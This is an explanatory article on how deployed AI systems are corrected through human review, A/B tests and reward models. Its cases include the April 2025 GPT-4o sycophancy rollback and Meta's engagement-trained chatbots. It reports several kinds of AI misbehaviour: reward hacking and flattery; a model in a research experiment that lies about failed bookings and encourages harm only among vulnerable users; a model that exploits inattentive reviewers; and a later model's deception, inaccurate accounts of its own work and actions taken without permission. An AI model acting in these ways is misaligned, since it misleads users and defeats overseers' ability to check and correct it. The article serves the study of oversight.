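# Feedback loops between deployed AI systems and the people who oversee them: human review, A/B tests, synthetic feedback and reviewer attention

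## How a deployed model is corrected after release

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer service keep changing the models after release, because users make requests that nobody tested beforehand, business rules change, and some faults appear only when real people use the model. In a feedback loop, the developer collects some of the system's outputs, asks people or other models to judge them, uses the judgements to change the system, and repeats the process. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year. OpenAI wrote this account after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had done well with test users.

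People take part in these loops as reviewers or annotators. A reviewer checks an output or action before or after it takes effect. An annotator is paid to rate, rank or rewrite outputs so that developers can train models on the results.

### The stages of the loop

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete loop at Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which it paid OpenAI to use for customer complaints, with a smaller model of its own. It deployed the new model to some of its customers while GPT-5.4 kept serving the rest.

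The next step is sampling, because close inspection takes too much effort to apply to every conversation. A screening model gives each finished conversation a suspicion score, and the system selects a limited number from three groups: the most suspicious conversations, the borderline ones, and some that scored low or concern rare subjects. Inspecting only the most suspicious would keep turning up the kinds of fault the screening model already detects, while a purely random sample would consist mostly of conversations without faults.

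In the judging stage, a model from an outside supplier writes up each selected case and cites evidence from the log for every conclusion, such as the order status at the time. An independent reviewer model then challenges the write-up. Cases still unsettled after this count as inconclusive or go to a person.

A confirmed fault may not require a change to the model, because the written procedure it followed may be wrong, a tool may have malfunctioned, or the judge may have erred. Jiang and colleagues train only on faults that they can trace to the model's own decisions, and the staff responsible for procedures and tools repair the rest. Without this sorting, training would teach the model to work around a broken tool. Instead of using a judgement as a training reward, someone can rewrite the instructions that the model receives with each request, and the change takes effect at once.

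If training does take place, the resulting candidate model must pass an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of tasks, before any user sees it. Keeta's evaluation uses 559 simulated complaints and measures the share of cases handled correctly and the share of conversations with a confirmed fault. Both scores are necessary because a model can have a low fault rate and still handle most cases incorrectly. One experimental candidate cut its fault rate to 1.88%, slightly better than the version the company later released, by passing conversations to human staff in the first turn, but it handled only 15.1% of the cases correctly.

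The last step is deciding whether to release the new version. At Keeta, a candidate must match the current version on the average of the two scores (with the fault rate reversed, so that a lower rate raises the average), hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval. OpenAI's process for ChatGPT also includes hands-on trials by experienced staff, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Jiang and colleagues call their system human-on-the-loop because improvement runs automatically while people control deployment, whereas in a human-in-the-loop system a person reviews every update. They completed five cycles in about ten weeks.

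### Where the judgements come from

The traditional source of feedback is paid annotators. A trained annotator typically reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, following the developer's written instructions, so the result measures the annotator's preference rather than the user's. This process is slow and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference at between $1 and more than $10. He describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early batches partly unusable while buyer and supplier work out what they want, and specialists in fields such as mathematics must be booked weeks ahead. Annotators also have preferences that aren't in the instructions, such as for long answers and for answers that agree with the person asking. They don't know what the user needed or what happened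 after the answer.

Some firms collect feedback on a model from staff who are already handling the case. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 40 customer-support workers at the lodging company Airbnb chose between two suggested replies, said whether they used one and why, and pointed out information that the model lacked. Each worker annotated about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work, or about 440 for the group. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

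Users also judge a model's outputs, without being paid. A user signal is an action that the developer treats as a judgement of the output, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a continued conversation. It arrives within moments and comes from the person who needed the output. But users rarely leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for programmers rated about 0.6% of turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about 0.1% for the heart emoji in Meta's AI chatbot. A service with 10,000 outputs a day would collect about 60 ratings at the higher rate and 10 at the lower.

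User feedback is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues decided against training on customer satisfaction because a bad rating may be about a late courier, the refund policy or the food. Han and colleagues observed that users seldom reward a model for declining a request, even when it was right to decline. User feedback also doesn't capture errors that users fail to notice.

An A/B test deals with part of this. The developer randomly assigns users to two versions of the system and compares what they do. Couriers are then late equally often for both groups, so a difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the versions. These tests require time and traffic. Keeta's comparisons ran for one to two weeks each, and in the last one, a lead of 1.7 percentage points in satisfaction could still easily have been due to chance. Han and colleagues gave each version at least a million prompts.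 At one heart per thousand messages, that makes about 1,000 hearts, with random variation of about 3% either way. Ten thousand prompts would bring about ten hearts, with random variation of about a third, which would hide any realistic improvement.

Even a large A/B test measures only what its metrics track. If the developer counts thumbs-up and return visits, the result doesn't show whether the advice was sound. The test also doesn't always show which change made the difference. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), about a search-ranking system, reports that the platform's live tests bundle many changes together, so nobody can attribute an effect to any one of them.

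Synthetic feedback is a judgement made by a model instead of a person. It measures how well an output fits the judging model's instructions and its learned idea of a good answer. A verdict takes seconds and, by Lambert's figures, costs less than a cent, compared with $1 to $10 for a human preference. Lambert calls such judgements low in noise and high in bias. Human annotators make scattered errors that partly cancel when a developer averages many judgements, but a model tends to repeat the same error, which averaging does not remove.

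A judging model also has no access to what the user knows but did not write down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave a judge the user's question and two revised answers, only one of which fixed what the user had complained about, but withheld the complaint. The judge picked the fixed answer in 34% to 54% of cases. These figures are uncertain because a model also decided which answers counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. With deliberately inserted errors, where agreement was strong, the judge was right in 55% to 81% of cases. Developers use judging models at such volume that even these error rates produce many wrong verdicts.

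### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that has to learn when to run the heater. It gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, the settings that earned points become more frequent, until it turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one without ever being given that rule.

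With a language model, the situation is a user's request and the action is a whole answer. Suppose the model writes four answers to "Where is my order?" and they score 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 0.4. One common training method adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the one scoring 0.9 more likely and answers like those scoring below the average less likely. Repeating this over many thousands of requests shifts the model's general behaviour.

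People cannot score that many answers, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts the judgement and supplies the score. A standard version learns from pairs. It gives each answer a number *r* and treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts an even chance that a person will choose either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the choices people made. A few tens of thousands of human choices can then influence training on any number of new answers, and so can any habits the annotators shared.

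The score doesn't show why an answer was rated well, so if the answer with 0.9 was both accurate and flattering, training strengthens both qualities. The reward is a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model trained hard on it learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to capture. This is called reward hacking. When Han and colleagues trained a model to earn hearts from users, it began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart as they say goodbye.

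Developers hold this back in two ways. They combine several rewards, for instance for correctness, safety and popularity, and the weights they choose then shape the result. They also charge the model for straying from where it started, so that training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where a large β keeps behaviour close to the old version and a small one leaves more room to chase the score. Jiang and colleagues do without a score altogether. They show a copy of the model what went wrong and a checked correction, and train the working model, which sees neither, to match the copy's choice of words.

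### How much twenty people can read

Human review is limited by reviewers' time. If a service produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes three minutes to review properly, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day, or 84 people working six hours each. Twenty people would have 120 hours, enough to review 2,400 outputs (24%) properly or to spend about 43 seconds on every output.

Which of the two is better depends on what the review is for. If 1% of outputs are bad, or 100 a day, a random 24% sample will contain about 24 of them, enough to estimate the fault rate to within roughly 0.4 percentage points. That works well for monitoring quality but poorly as a barrier, because the other 76 bad outputs reach users unreviewed.

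Reviewers who spend 43 seconds on every output see all 100 bad ones each day. If careful reading catches 90% of the bad outputs in a sample, it stops about 22 a day, so quick review stops more if it catches over 22%. Hurried review of everything can therefore be the right choice for blocking harm, though it raises more false alarms and produces much worse training data. A screening model changes the comparison by sending people the outputs most likely to be faulty first, but reviewers will then never see the faults the model misses unless someone reserves some reviews for outputs it ranks low.

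### How to measure a reviewer

Each review has one of four outcomes, since the output is either bad or acceptable and the reviewer either flags or approves it. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer flags. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer approves, and it is the easiest to record because it doesn't require knowing which outputs were bad.

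Two reviewers have the same queue of 1,000 outputs, 30 of which are bad. One reads carefully, while the other flags 30 items more or less at random.

| | 30 bad outputs | 970 acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer flags | 27 | 3 |
| Careful reviewer approves | 3 | 967 |
| Inattentive reviewer flags | 1 | 29 |
| Inattentive reviewer approves | 29 | 941 |

Both reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 outputs, a rate of 97%. The careful reviewer has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while the inattentive reviewer has about 3% for each. The careful reviewer approves 3 bad outputs and the inattentive one approves 29, practically the same proportion as if nobody had reviewed them.

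With *p* for the share of bad items, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the approval rate is

1 − [p × D + (1 − p) × F].

The approval rate alone is not enough to determine the three unknown numbers. It may rise because the model has improved, because the reviewer has stopped looking, or both. To find *D*, someone has to check independently which items are faulty, which is laborious when faults are rare. A second reader would have to go through over 300 of the careful reviewer's approvals for each missed fault. The alternative is to add known bad items to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

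The difference between the two reviewers grows once their verdicts are used for training. Of the careful reviewer's 30 rejections, 27 are correct, but 29 of the inattentive reviewer's rejections are wrong, and a model trained on them learns to avoid acceptable answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) fear that a system rewarded for tired people's approvals could also learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny. They did not measure this effect, but their argument follows from how reward hacking works, since a model can exploit the reviewer's inattention as a weakness in its reward.

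### What time does to reviewers

A reviewer with a 90% detection rate on Monday morning may not keep it, because four effects can lower it over different timescales.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It acts within a single decision, so it can affect even the first item a new, rested reviewer sees. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a reviewer's ability to detect problems the longer they work without a break. It develops over minutes or hours, and rest largely reverses it.

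Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or item that someone has seen many times without consequence. It depends more on the number of repetitions than on the time of day, and can build up over days or weeks. Someone who has clicked "allow" on 500 harmless requests may hardly read the next one, even when well rested. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users keep approving an AI system's requests but no longer pay close attention to them. In practice, this is probably a mix of habituation and ordinary tiredness.

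Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with automation. It takes months or years and can go unnoticed as long as the machine works well. Practicing without the machine might restore the ability, but taking a break does not.

Vigilance decrement, habituation, automation bias and deskilling can all lead a reviewer to miss the same fault, so a single average cannot separate them. Comparing the first and last hour of a shift tests for vigilance decrement, and comparing early and late weeks at the same hour of the day tests for habituation. Testing for automation bias requires having people review the same items with and without the machine's suggestion. Testing for deskilling requires measuring their unaided work before and after the months of assistance. Mitchell and colleagues propose two warning signs that are easier to measure: review times that shrink while approvals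 hold steady, and a falling rate of disagreement with the machine. Either can also have an innocent cause, since people get quicker with practice and models improve.

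## ChatGPT, April 2025: good A/B results and a bad update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that had passed through every stage of the company's release process. The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI published just after the withdrawal. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

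Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it rewrote the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

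### What the checks found

The new version did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour. The evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that work into a release test. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

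The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause direct harm, but they also covered answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. A model that praised a well-meaning user's bad business plan would have passed all of these tests.

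According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these candidates on a small share of its users, recording thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A candidate that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

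Only the hands-on trials gave any warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. It said some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees told them that this team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it acknowledged in May.

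### Why OpenAI followed the A/B test

The people deciding on the release had many good scores and the impressions of a few testers, who could not back them with a bad score. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and a week later said this was the wrong call. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that such a release involves hundreds of signals. He argues that researchers build their careers on improving measured scores and, with so many available, can easily think nothing important is missing. Testers' impressions are also hard to act on, since new models often feel strange in ways nobody can specify.

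There may have been a commercial reason as well. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Some of Lambert's colleagues suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He disagrees, partly because people who train model behaviour at the leading companies told him they were not working on user retention. This is compatible with the newspaper's reporting, because the people who train the candidate models need not be the people who choose between them. If a company trains ten candidates without considering retention and then releases the one that brings the most users back, retention has still shaped the product.

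People rate an answer soon after reading it, but the harm from bad encouragement comes later, if they act on it, so a larger A/B test would not have helped. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Frequent use is also an ambiguous sign of whether a chatbot is helping people. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. ChatGPT may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or distressed may use a chatbot more often. Either way, an A/B test that treats more daily use as an improvement would rate a new version higher if these people spent more time on it.

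Changes in small groups are also hard to see in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical A/B test with 10,000 people on each version, that would be about seven people on each version. The update could have made the seven who received it much worse without visibly changing the average.

### How one reward weakens another

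The April update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about the cereal café, and the model writes a candid answer, which explains why the café would probably fail, and a flattering one, which praises the idea. At first, training uses a primary reward for accuracy and good conduct (weight 0.7) and a style reward (weight 0.3). The developer then adds a thumbs reward (weight 0.3) and reduces the other two so the weights still sum to 1.

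| | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Style reward | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.3 | 0.9 | none | 0.3 |
| Total with old weights | 0.74 | 0.56 | | |
| Total with new weights | 0.61 | 0.66 | | |

With the old weights, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 and wins by 0.18. With the new weights, it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61 and loses by 0.05. The primary reward still has the largest weight and favours the candid answer, but a reward's effect on the result is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores. That difference is twice as large for the thumbs reward as for the primary reward, so the thumbs reward adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the flattering answer, while the primary reward adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the candid one.

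Adding the thumbs reward without changing the old weights would not prevent this. The flattering answer would have the higher total reward as soon as the new reward's weight exceeded 0.3. Once it does, training makes flattering answers more common, so later comparisons are increasingly between two flattering answers. The more flattering one tends to score higher on thumbs, so the model keeps moving in that direction until the other rewards, or the penalty for moving away from the starting model, outweigh the gain.

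Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward model was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answer. Someone who seriously proposed the cereal café would be judging an answer about their own idea, while a paid annotator would have no stake in it.

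It isn't certain how much of the problem came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had also seen ChatGPT's memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases. The employees' account is firmer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

However, the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI restored GG anyway because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March, so it probably strengthened a tendency the model already had.

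### What a thumbs-down is worth

Users' ratings can still be useful. OpenAI still defends them, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Lambert agrees that people press the button out of frustration. He is less sure what a thumbs-up means, and has long wondered who regularly gives one. Users' complaints also helped end the episode within days of the release, which OpenAI's own evaluations had favoured. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a user's objection can contain information that a judging model doesn't have.

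Someone who reads the conversation behind a thumbs-down can find out whether the answer was wrong, the tool was broken or the user disliked the truth. Using the rating directly as a training reward skips this step. A developer can limit the damage by giving the rating little influence, as Meta did when it made user signals secondary in training its social chatbots.

### An experiment with simulated users

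Researchers had warned about this kind of training five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by another model. Most of the experiments started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. The model held short conversations in four settings: a therapy-like chat, a booking service, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. After each round of training, the researchers repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. Their method needs only individual good or bad labels, so it suits thumbs data, where users rarely compare two answers.

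In the booking setting, the tool failed with an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The bad ratings reflected a real fault in the tool, but training penalised the answers that disclosed it.

Williams and colleagues divided users of the therapy-like chat into two groups. Most rewarded sound advice. A minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from the descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This earned the highest total reward because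 each group got the answers it rated well. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a system would see two from the vulnerable group on average, with about a 13% chance of seeing none.

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Using a judging model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking service, it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but that model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, the reasoning usually described the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it would not reliably have exposed the problem.

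Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference at all from the original model. OpenAI could therefore expect only limited help from adding a sycophancy evaluation. Such a test can detect a model that flatters everyone, but it may miss one that flatters only certain people unless the test includes conversations with people like them.

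The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, conversations lasted one or two turns, and the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues call the setting about harmful advice unrealistic, but argue that the central result requires only a small fraction of real users to give this kind of feedback. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback misled real people in lower-stakes tasks.

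The flattery in ChatGPT differed in that it was widespread, which helps explain why users noticed it within two days. Far fewer people would have complained if the update had affected only a small group who welcomed it. ChatGPT's memory could give a model the kind of personal background that the simulated users' descriptions supplied.

### What OpenAI changed, and the release it cancelled

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions before launch, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its earlier statement, it had promised to give heavy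 weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that solving the problem fully would take larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. It was less validating, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That target did not break any of the commitments from May, but it meant that the company still had a strong interest in daily visits, the measure on which HH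 had done so well.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of the model's behaviour. It was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

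Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect, as it was less likely to stop before completing a task. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. As with the April 2025 update, a gain in one desirable quality came with a loss in another, though OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the decline.

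Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra fits the commitment to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now overrule a good A/B result. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in formal tests, so nobody had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, so a bad release would have harmed it more than usual. A harder case would be another version like HH that users prefer and that passes the formal evaluations, but that experienced testers think is slightly off.

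## Meta's social chatbots: fifteen model generations trained for engagement

Frequent use was one of several measures that favoured HH at OpenAI. Meta made frequent use the declared goal for the model behind its AI characters, which are named chatbots with personalities that people create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed fifteen versions of this model, starting from Llama 3.1. V1 to V7 came before the public launch in July 2024, and V8 to V15 came after it. According to the abstract, deployments ended in April 2025, but according to the introduction, work on the fifteen versions continued until September 2025. The release dates in the appendix fit the abstract better, since they end with V15 on 25 March 2025.

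Other companies had already trained chatbots for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform, trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. They used the model to discard weak replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

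Meta measures engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of test days on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engage at all. If three users chat on seven, two and zero days of a week, breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0/7) / 3, or 43%. If the first two send 80 and 20 messages, depth is 50. If the third user starts chatting because of a better version and sends five messages, depth falls to 35 although nobody chats less, so Meta needs both numbers.

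Neither number can be used directly as a training reward, because each measures a large group's behaviour over a week, while training needs a score for every answer. Meta therefore trains reward models to predict which answers people will find engaging, adjusts the chat model by a limited amount to raise its scores, and then measures real engagement again.

### Choosing conversations for annotators

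Each cycle begins with logs of millions of conversations, far more than Meta can use. Automated filters remove unsafe material and anything that could identify a person. A small language model then converts each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar lists. The system uses these lists to group the prompts and drop near-duplicates.

Finally, Meta adjusts the sample to fit set limits. At least 10% must come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter. No character may supply more than 3%, so that the model doesn't mostly learn the manner of a few popular ones. Meta also balances language, region, conversation length, difficulty and what the user wanted. The resulting sample is better for training than for measuring quality, because a fault that occurs in thousands of nearly identical conversations looks much rarer once the duplicates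 are removed.

Alongside this user traffic, Meta collects internal traffic, in which contractors, researchers and content specialists talk to the model through a separate interface.

### What annotators see and decide

Annotators either read a finished conversation and judge the last answer or answers (static annotation), or talk to the character themselves and judge its answers after every turn (interactive annotation). They choose the more engaging of two answers, respond to questions about quality, and rewrite poor answers. Meta discards some pairs beforehand, such as those where one answer is much longer or has many more emojis, so that the reward model doesn't just learn to score answers by length or emojis.

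A separate group of tasks concerns steerability, or how well the model keeps to the personality and instructions that a character's creator wrote. Annotators mildly provoke the character, mark answers that break its description, and write a better answer if both options fail.

To keep annotators focused, Meta shows them only the character's description, the conversation and the responses they have to judge. Many of the questions have changed over time, but Meta always asks about the two most common faults, which were refusing a harmless request and using a stock phrase that recurs across conversations. Fixed questions make annotators' answers from different months easier to compare, and the reduced view leaves less to read. Nie and colleagues don't test whether either measure keeps annotators attentive, and they report no detection rates, planted test items, working hours or comparisons of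 the same annotator over time.

To test whether annotators agree, Meta had three people independently judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. The pointwise reward model, which scores one answer at a time, matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time before this training and 58.9% to 60.2% afterwards, depending on the training labels, so training seemed to have almost no effect. But on pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Labels from single annotators were good enough to train the model but too noisy to show that it had improved.

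A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 60.8% of the September choices in interactive conversations, but only 50% to 51%, about chance, in the October, November and December batches. Nie and colleagues attribute this drop to changes in the conversations, but annotator drift, a gradual change in how people judge, could also explain it. Tired annotators or new staff with different tastes would produce the same drop. Later reward models, trained on all the batches, still predicted the September choices at least as well as before, so a complete reversal of standards is unlikely, but annotators could still have slowly become less attentive. Meta could have checked for drift by giving annotators some of the September pairs again in December.

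### How choices become scores

The formula in the first section, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer, is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Meta's preference models use it too. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

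In words, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose.

Suppose a user tells a pirate character about a bad day at work, and the model scores one answer 2.5 and another 1.5. The gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of about 73% that the annotator will prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the annotator chooses that answer and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the annotator chooses the other. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer, so it is 0.73 after the wrong prediction and 0.27 after the right one.

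The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Scores for different prompts therefore can't be compared. Meta at first looked for difficult prompts to train on by picking those with low average scores. But long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, and this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Meta now picks prompts on which the model's own answers differ widely in score, since those leave the most room for improvement.

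Meta trains two kinds of preference model on these choices. The pointwise model gives each answer its own score, which reinforcement learning requires. The pairwise model compares two answers and predicts which one the annotator would choose. It can't score a single answer, but it can be used to check the trained chat model. If the chat model has learned to exploit peculiarities of the pointwise score, its answers may not be preferred by the pairwise model, which has a different structure. This check is limited because both preference models learn from the same annotators.

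### Why user signals stayed secondary

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after an answer. One, called p(continue), estimates the chance that the user writes again within ten minutes. Others predict a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart or a written comment.

The main reward came from annotators because Meta could control which pairs they saw and check the quality of their choices, whereas the user data remained noisy after heavy filtering. User signals also had other faults. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs would ask fewer questions and write more. They often gave a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, which rewarded flattery of the kind seen in the April 2025 version of ChatGPT. Thumbs-up were more common for some activities than others, which let the signal model score an answer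 by its subject instead of its quality. A user who had enjoyed the earlier conversation might also approve of a weak last answer.

Han and colleagues had used a user signal as a direct reward in Meta's general chatbot, and their results support this caution. With a weight of 0.3 on predicted hearts, users gave 28% more hearts in an A/B test, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%.

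For the characters, Meta used only p(continue) and p(thumb up), and only to help select training examples. A small bias can grow with every round of reinforcement learning because the model keeps generating new answers, whereas selection can pick only from answers the model has already written.

Using annotators instead of users made the reward less noisy, but the goal was still engagement. Meta asked the annotators which answer was more engaging and never asked which was better for the user.

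### From training to release

Rejection sampling, the selection step, produces the first training examples. For each prompt, Meta picks a suitable model from a group that includes 405-billion-parameter models, which it doesn't deploy because the 70-billion-parameter ones run more efficiently. The chosen model writes several answers, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one if its score exceeds a threshold. Meta repeats this for every version so the examples reflect recent conversations.

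The new chat model learns to imitate these answers, along with examples for safety, image generation and general skills. A short second stage trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers, mainly to fix urgent safety and style problems. Reinforcement learning then raises the pointwise score. This stage takes real conversations up to a certain point and trains the model only on the next answer, which avoids simulating the user.

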